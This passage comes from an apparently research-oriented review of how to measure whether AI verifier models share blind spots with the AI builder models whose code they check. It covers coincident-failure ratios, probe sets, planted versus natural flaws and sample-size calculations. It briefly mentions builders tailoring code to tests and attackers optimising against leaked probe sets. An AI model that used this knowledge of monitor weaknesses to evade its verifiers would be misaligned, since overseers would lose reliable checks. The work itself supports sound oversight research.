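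Ghanem recommends that reviewers form a judgement before they see the machine's verdict, and cites Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on the machine when a design required this. Ghanem also recommends planting flaws for reviewers to find and having reviewers practise regularly without AI. Parasuraman and Manzey found that even experts stopped checking properly when automation was reliably right, and became vigilant again when its reliability varied. These findings come from other kinds of work, so they support trying the same measures in code review but don't show how many more flaws reviewers would catch.

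Human programmers have common origins too. They read the same textbooks and copy the same habits, and Knight and Leveson's students failed on the same inputs although they worked separately. Ghanem argues that a reviewer's value as a check depends on the covariance between the reviewer's misses and the builder's errors. Two engineers with the same education may overlook the same flaws, so adding the second would help little. Either could still be a good check on a model if those flaws aren't the ones the model tends to write.

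Ghanem expects this covariance to be lower for a person than for another model. Ghanem's evidence comes from outside code review. Altered inputs that reliably fool machine classifiers affect people much less, and only when people have very little time. But models learned to program largely from human code, which is a reason to expect some overlap in their errors. If many programmers forget ownership checks, a model may have picked up the habit from them, and a human reviewer with the same habit will miss the omission. Ghanem accepts that only measurement can show whether a particular person's errors are independent of a particular model's.

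## Measuring independence between roles in a working pipeline

A company can test its builder and verifier together to find out whether they share blind spots. Standards have instead relied on indirect signs of independence, such as who does, directs and pays for the checking.

### What the standards count as independent

IEEE 1012 is an engineering standard for checking that software meets its requirements and serves its intended use. An annex to the 2004 edition defines independence by three conditions (IEEE, 2005). Technical independence requires checkers who took no part in development and who form their own understanding of the problem. Managerial independence requires a separate organisation that chooses what to examine and can report its findings without the developers' approval. Financial independence requires a budget the developers don't control. According to the annex, regulations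 and standards generally require all three for software whose failure could cost lives. The current edition came out in August 2025 (IEEE, 2025).

Ghanem argues that two organisations can meet all three conditions and still use the same model. The developers of the invoice application and an outside auditor could have separate staff, managers and budgets, yet both ask the same model whether the invoice route is safe.

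The 2004 text anticipates part of this problem. It tells verifiers to use their own tools, and to test any tool they share with the developers for errors that could hide errors in the software. National Academies Press' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a review of Space Shuttle software, gives the same advice. It also warns that checkers inside the developer's company are vulnerable to errors of omission, because both teams work in the same environment and culture. A model that both sides use could count as a shared tool, but the IEEE annex exempts off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use, and that exemption might come to cover a popular model. Even if the model were tested, it could pass a general test and still miss the flaws that models in its family tend to write.

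### Ghanem's protocol

Ghanem's alternative is to measure each pair of roles on a probe set, a collection of cases whose flaws are known. The set includes flaws from the builder's own work, flaws planted without the builder's involvement, and matching code without flaws.

Suppose a builder writes 10,000 routes and 400 of them are flawed. The verifier misses 30% of the planted flaws, so if its failures were independent of the builder's, about 120 flawed routes would escape. If 160 escape, the coincident-failure ratio (observed escapes divided by expected escapes) is 1.33. Ghanem asks for a separate ratio and confidence interval for each class of flaw, because a verifier's failures can be independent of the builder's on memory errors but correlated with them on access rules.

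The protocol is meant to test two of the predictions already described:

- H1: shared origins go with a ratio above 1, especially for flaws of meaning. A ratio statistically indistinguishable from 1 in every class would refute this.
- H2: using different models lowers the ratio, but vendor names predict it poorly. Vendor identity explaining most of the variation between pairs would refute this.

Both conditions for refutation need tightening. A study could appear to refute H1 only because it is small. With 50 flaws in each group, it would miss a true difference between 40% and 30% about four times in five. It would be better to set in advance the largest excess that counts as negligible, and reject H1 only if the whole confidence interval lies below it. H2 has the opposite problem, because noise can prevent its refutation. If more than half of the variation between measured ratios is sampling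 error, vendor identity can't explain most of that variation, even if vendor identity is the only real cause. Researchers would have to estimate the sampling error and remove it before testing H2.

Because flaws that are hard for everyone also raise the ratio, the protocol needs comparison verifiers and carefully chosen comparison flaws as well.

### A study in which the builder made no mistakes

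Sion and April adapt the three IEEE conditions to AI agents. The verifier must not see the builder's conversation, reasoning or tests. The software that runs the builder must not start, configure or stop the verifier. They replace financial independence with independence of incentives, so nobody may reward the verifier for approving the builder's work.

They also propose that a person approve a Verification Contract before any code exists. For each requirement, the contract lists what must be true and what evidence would show it. For example, if users may read only their own documents, one piece of evidence is that the tests fail whenever someone weakens an ownership check in the program. The verifier finalizes its first tests from the specification alone, before reading the code. The builder receives examples of failures but never the tests, so it can't tailor its code to them.

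Their experiment tested the two-stage checking but not the contracts. It asked four questions:

1. How far do a builder's own tests overstate the correctness of its code?
2. Does an independent verifier detect more faults, and does a different model add anything?
3. Do the two stages of checking find different faults?
4. How accurate are the resulting decisions to release or block the software?

Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, five times each, and wrote tests for them. A second instance of Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote its own tests in a new session. Both sets of tests then ran against versions of the services with 46 planted faults. The second instance's tests detected about 95% of the faults on average, compared with 85% for the builder's. The builder had usually written the tricky parts correctly without testing them. For example, one service used a key to prevent duplicate payments.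 The builder correctly tied this key to the user, but its tests never detected a planted fault that tied it to the login session instead.

A GPT-5.5 verifier also detected 85%. Claude did better on 13 of the 46 faults and GPT-5.5 on none, but the Claude verifier used almost twice as many tokens. Sion and April compared only one pair of models and can't separate the effect of origin from that of ability, so their result doesn't show that a second company's model is generally useless.

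The study couldn't measure a coincident-failure ratio because all the builder's final programs passed the hidden tests, so they contained none of the builder's own flaws for the verifiers to miss. On the first question, self-testing had therefore not overstated correctness. On the third, most of the detection came from the tests written before the verifier saw the code. The fourth could be answered only for correct programs. To measure shared blind spots, researchers need tasks hard enough that a good builder fails some of them.

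### Choosing fair comparison flaws

Planted flaws can be easier to find than the builder's natural ones, which makes any verifier look correlated with the builder. In *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026), twelve models reviewed chip designs written in Verilog, a hardware description language. On the same 42 designs, they missed 28 of 504 natural bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones, which were small automatic edits.

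The first miss rate is about 3.1 times the second. Qwen models wrote the natural bugs, and none of the twelve reviewers was a Qwen model. A company that used these planted bugs for comparison could therefore get a ratio of about 3 even when the models writing and reviewing the code come from different families.

Asking a model to plant more realistic flaws may not solve this. *BugPilot* (2025) reports that bugs agents inserted on request were typically far simpler than real ones. Bugs that agents introduced by accident while adding a feature were the hardest for the three models tested. In *WitnessGym* (2026), however, planted and historical bugs looked alike to two models that compared 700 of each without knowing which were which. The bugs came from the same projects and were similar in size. But a planted bug can look realistic and still be easier to find, so its difficulty needs a separate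 check.

One check is to have reviewers from outside both families examine the planted flaws and the builder's own, then select planted flaws that they miss as often as the builder's. Human reviewers are best for this because models that share the blind spot would also miss the affected flaws, which would make those flaws look hard and hide the effect being studied.

A simpler solution is to test every combination of builder and verifier from two families, as suggested earlier, but with flaws the builders make by accident on the same tasks instead of planted ones. *Bounded Loops* (2026) proposes part of this design, in which model A plants flaws and the researchers compare how many get past A's checks and how many get past model B's. Without flaws from B too, the comparison can't show whether B's checks are more independent or just better.

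Someone also has to confirm that the flaws are real. Mahmud found six designs labelled faulty that had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. They accounted for half the bugs the reviewers had apparently missed. Three of them also created a false blind spot, in which most reviewers seemed to miss 30% to 50% of one model's bugs. After Mahmud removed those three, nine of the twelve reviewers missed none.

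### Counting false alarms

A verifier can miss few faults simply because it rejects most of the designs it reviews. In Mahmud's study, GPT-4.1 missed 2 of 114 faulty designs and Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended reasoning missed 3, but GPT-4.1 also rejected 67 of the 114 correct designs, while Claude rejected 2. GPT-4.1 therefore looks slightly better if only misses are counted, although it was far less useful as a reviewer.

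Flagging a flawed program for the wrong reason shouldn't count as finding the flaw. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty designs faulty but correctly explained the fault in only 41%. Models shouldn't be the only judges of these explanations, because both models that Mahmud used as judges rated their own family's explanations more favourably.

False alarms also help to explain why a verifier misses its own family's flaws. It might be unable to see them, or it might be more lenient towards code in a familiar style. A standard measure of how well a judge separates good cases from bad ones can distinguish the two:

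$$d' = z(\text{share of flaws caught}) - z(\text{share of sound code flagged})$$

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. Suppose a verifier catches 60% of the flaws in its own family's code and wrongly flags 5% of the sound code. For another family's code, the figures are 70% and 8%. Then d′ is 0.25 + 1.64 = 1.9 for its own family and 0.52 + 1.41 = 1.9 for the other. The verifier separates good code from bad equally well in both cases, but it is more lenient towards its own family. Stricter instructions might fix that, whereas a blind spot would lower d′ and require a different verifier. This test works only if the probe set contains sound code from both families.

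### Varying context, lineage and vendor separately

Replacing a verifier that has seen the builder's conversation with another company's model in a new session changes the context, the base model and the vendor all at once. If more flaws are caught, nobody can tell which change helped. To isolate context, the company can run the builder's own model in both the original session and a new one. To separate lineage from vendor, it needs four kinds of verifier, all with the same instructions and tools:

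| | Builder's company | Another company |
|---|---|---|
| Builder's base model | A related model from the same company | The same open base model, adapted by another company |
| Different base model | A separately trained model from the same company | An unrelated model |

Comparing the rows shows the effect of lineage, and comparing the columns shows the effect of the vendor. The top right cell requires a builder whose base model is public.

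*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) varied model and vendor in this way, though not for code review. In its main experiment, one agent handed its work to another in 18,000 tasks. When both agents were copies of a small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either failed. Using a different model for one agent weakened the link between their failures in all six comparisons, but using one from a different vendor had no consistent further effect. This gives H2 limited support. The second agent worked from the first agent's output, so the first agent's mistakes may have caused some of the second's failures, and a reviewer looking for mistakes might behave differently.

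Their data also show why the verifiers need similar ability. The agents in one pair, from different companies, failed on 38% and 37% of tasks, and those in another pair failed on 1.7% and 5.9%. The Jaccard similarity of their failures was 0.79 for the first pair and 0.29 for the second. The order reverses for the coincident-failure ratio, which the published counts imply is about 2.4 for the first pair and 17 for the second, whose failures were much rarer. Bhardwaj and colleagues warn against comparing how strongly failures are linked between pairs with very different failure rates.

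### How many flaws a measurement needs

Suppose a verifier misses 40% of the builder's flaws and 30% of equally difficult comparison flaws. The number of flaws needed in each group to detect that difference is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the miss rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With 0.40 and 0.30, n is about 356. If 4% of the builder's outputs are flawed, the company needs some 8,900 outputs to collect that many.

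That is for one class of flaw. If the 4% is spread evenly over six classes, it takes about 53,400 outputs to collect 356 flaws in each. Testing the six classes separately at the 5% level gives a 26% chance of at least one false positive, and correcting for that requires even more outputs.

Better verifiers are harder to study. If the miss rates are 4% and 3% instead of 40% and 30%, the ratio is still 1.33, but each group needs about 5,300 flaws, or about 132,500 outputs from the builder. Large companies may produce enough code for this. Finding out which outputs are flawed is harder, because it takes a more thorough check than the verifier under test.

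Using two builders and two verifiers reduces the work. Suppose each verifier misses 40% of its own family's flaws and 30% of the other family's. The miss rate of the verifier related to the first builder is 10 points higher than the other verifier's on the first builder's flaws and 10 points lower on the second builder's, so the two differences are 20 points apart. About 177 flaws from each builder are enough, because both verifiers review every flaw.

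All these figures are calculated as if each flaw were a separate piece of evidence. If a builder omits the ownership check from ten routes in one application, a verifier will probably catch all ten or miss all ten. With five similar flaws per project and a correlation of 0.2 between the verifier's results on them, the 356 becomes about 640. Reviewing one flaw repeatedly gives a more precise estimate of its miss rate but doesn't add flaws to the sample.

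### Reading the results

If the builders and verifiers come from model families A and B, the results might follow one of the patterns below. Builder B's flaws are the comparison for builder A's.

| Pattern | Verifier A misses | Verifier B misses | Ratios for builder A with verifiers A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference | 30% of A's flaws, 30% of B's | 30% of A's, 30% of B's | 1.0 and 1.0 |
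| Verifier A is weaker | 40% of A's, 40% of B's | 30% of A's, 30% of B's | 1.0 and 1.0 |
| High ratio for every verifier | 40% of A's, 30% of B's | 40% of A's, 30% of B's | 1.33 and 1.33 |
| High ratio only within the family | 40% of A's, 30% of B's | 30% of A's, 40% of B's | 1.33 and 0.75 |

A ratio near 1 means that the verifier's miss rate on the comparison flaws is a reasonable estimate of its miss rate on the builder's flaws, for that class and that mix of work. Many flaws can still escape, as the second pattern shows. The ratio is also imprecise. If a verifier misses 30% of the flaws in each group and each group has 356 flaws, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.80 to 1.25. And if both builders learned the same blind spot from public code, their flaws will be equally hard for every model to catch and the ratio will still be 1. Detecting a shared blind spot would take flaws written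 by people, or human reviewers.

If the ratio is high for every verifier, builder A's flaws are harder for models to find, and buying a verifier from company B won't help. Human reviewers can help explain why. If they find the same flaws easily, the models probably share a weakness. If they struggle too, the flaws are probably hard to find, or the specification is unclear.

A high ratio only within the family supports the case for shared origins. It justifies using a verifier from outside the family for that class of flaw, provided the verifier is good enough. It doesn't show whether the base model, the alignment training or the company's own data caused the overlap, and two families are too few to support a general rule. It also wouldn't prove the three-role hypothesis, which also requires measuring how often the builder, defender and tester all fail on the same case.

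### Updates and leaks

Ghanem recommends measuring again whenever the model, vendor or fine-tuning changes in either role. Changing the verifier requires less work, because the new one can review flaws that the company has already collected. A new builder makes different flaws, so the company has to start collecting again, and the better the builder, the longer that takes. If only 1% of its outputs are flawed, finding 356 flaws requires 35,600 outputs. The company might reduce this work by continuing to test new verifiers on the old flaws and collecting new flaws only in the riskiest classes, such as access control.

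A team that checks its results every week and stops as soon as they look good will be too optimistic, because an ordinary confidence interval assumes a sample size fixed in advance. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a way to certify reliability that remains valid whenever the team stops.

Ghanem also warns that an attacker who learns the contents of a probe set can optimise against it, and advises companies to keep probe sets secret and rotate them. Leaks can distort the ratio even without an attacker. Suppose the planted flaws enter the verifier's training data and its miss rate on them falls from 30% to 15%, while it still misses 40% of the builder's new flaws. The ratio doubles from 1.33 to 2.67, although the verifier is no worse at reviewing the builder's code. Including a few unused flaws in each round would reveal this, because the verifier would miss noticeably more of them than of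 the old ones.

### Flaws that nobody knows about

A probe set can contain only flaws that someone has found, and one built from bugs that maintainers have fixed would leave out much of what models can find. In *PROBE*, only about 7% of coding agents' reports matched bugs that the maintainers had fixed, yet a panel of models judged about 85% of the reports valid. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the bugs judged valid would still be unfixed after ten years. The bugs that maintainers had fixed included more failures that users can see, while the agents found more logical errors with subtle effects. A probe set based on either source alone would therefore leave out many bugs of the other kind.

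Researchers sometimes estimate how many flaws a program has by comparing two searches. If each finds 80 flaws and 64 are the same, the estimated total is 80 × 80 / 64 = 100. This assumes that the searches are independent, so the method is least reliable when their errors are correlated. Suppose there are 100 flaws, but the searches share blind spots and have 76 finds in common. The estimate then falls to about 84. The searches have together found 84 flaws, so the estimate implies that none remain when there are still 16.

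When people, fuzzers, formal tools or a later incident reveal a new flaw, the company can run its verifiers on the old code to see which would have missed it. Recording which model wrote the code and which wrote each check makes this possible. *Bounded Loops* suggests flagging cases where the same model did both, as organisations flag a conflict of interest.

### When the correlated verifier is the better one

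For a single verifier, the number of escaped flaws depends on its miss rate on the builder's own flaws. That rate is its miss rate on comparison flaws, m, multiplied by its ratio, ρ. An outside verifier lets fewer flaws through only if

$$\rho_{\text{outside}} \times m_{\text{outside}} < \rho_{\text{related}} \times m_{\text{related}}$$

In Sion and April's study, the Claude verifier missed about 5% of the planted faults and the GPT-5.5 verifier missed about 15%. If GPT-5.5's ratio were 1, GPT-5.5 would be the better choice for checking Claude's code only if Claude's ratio exceeded about 3.

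If a company can afford two verifiers, even a weak outside one may be worth adding if it catches flaws that the strong one misses. In this experiment, GPT-5.5 didn't detect any of the planted faults more often than Claude did, so it would have added little. The result might have been different for the builder's own flaws, but there were none to test.

False alarms complicate the choice of verifier. When Sion and April reran the tests after fixing a defect in their own software, the Claude verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs, and GPT-5.5's in none. Most of those blocks came from invalid tests. Without these, Claude's remaining tests would have blocked a correct program in 2 runs. The Claude verifier was the better detector, but its results needed more human checking before anyone could rely on them.
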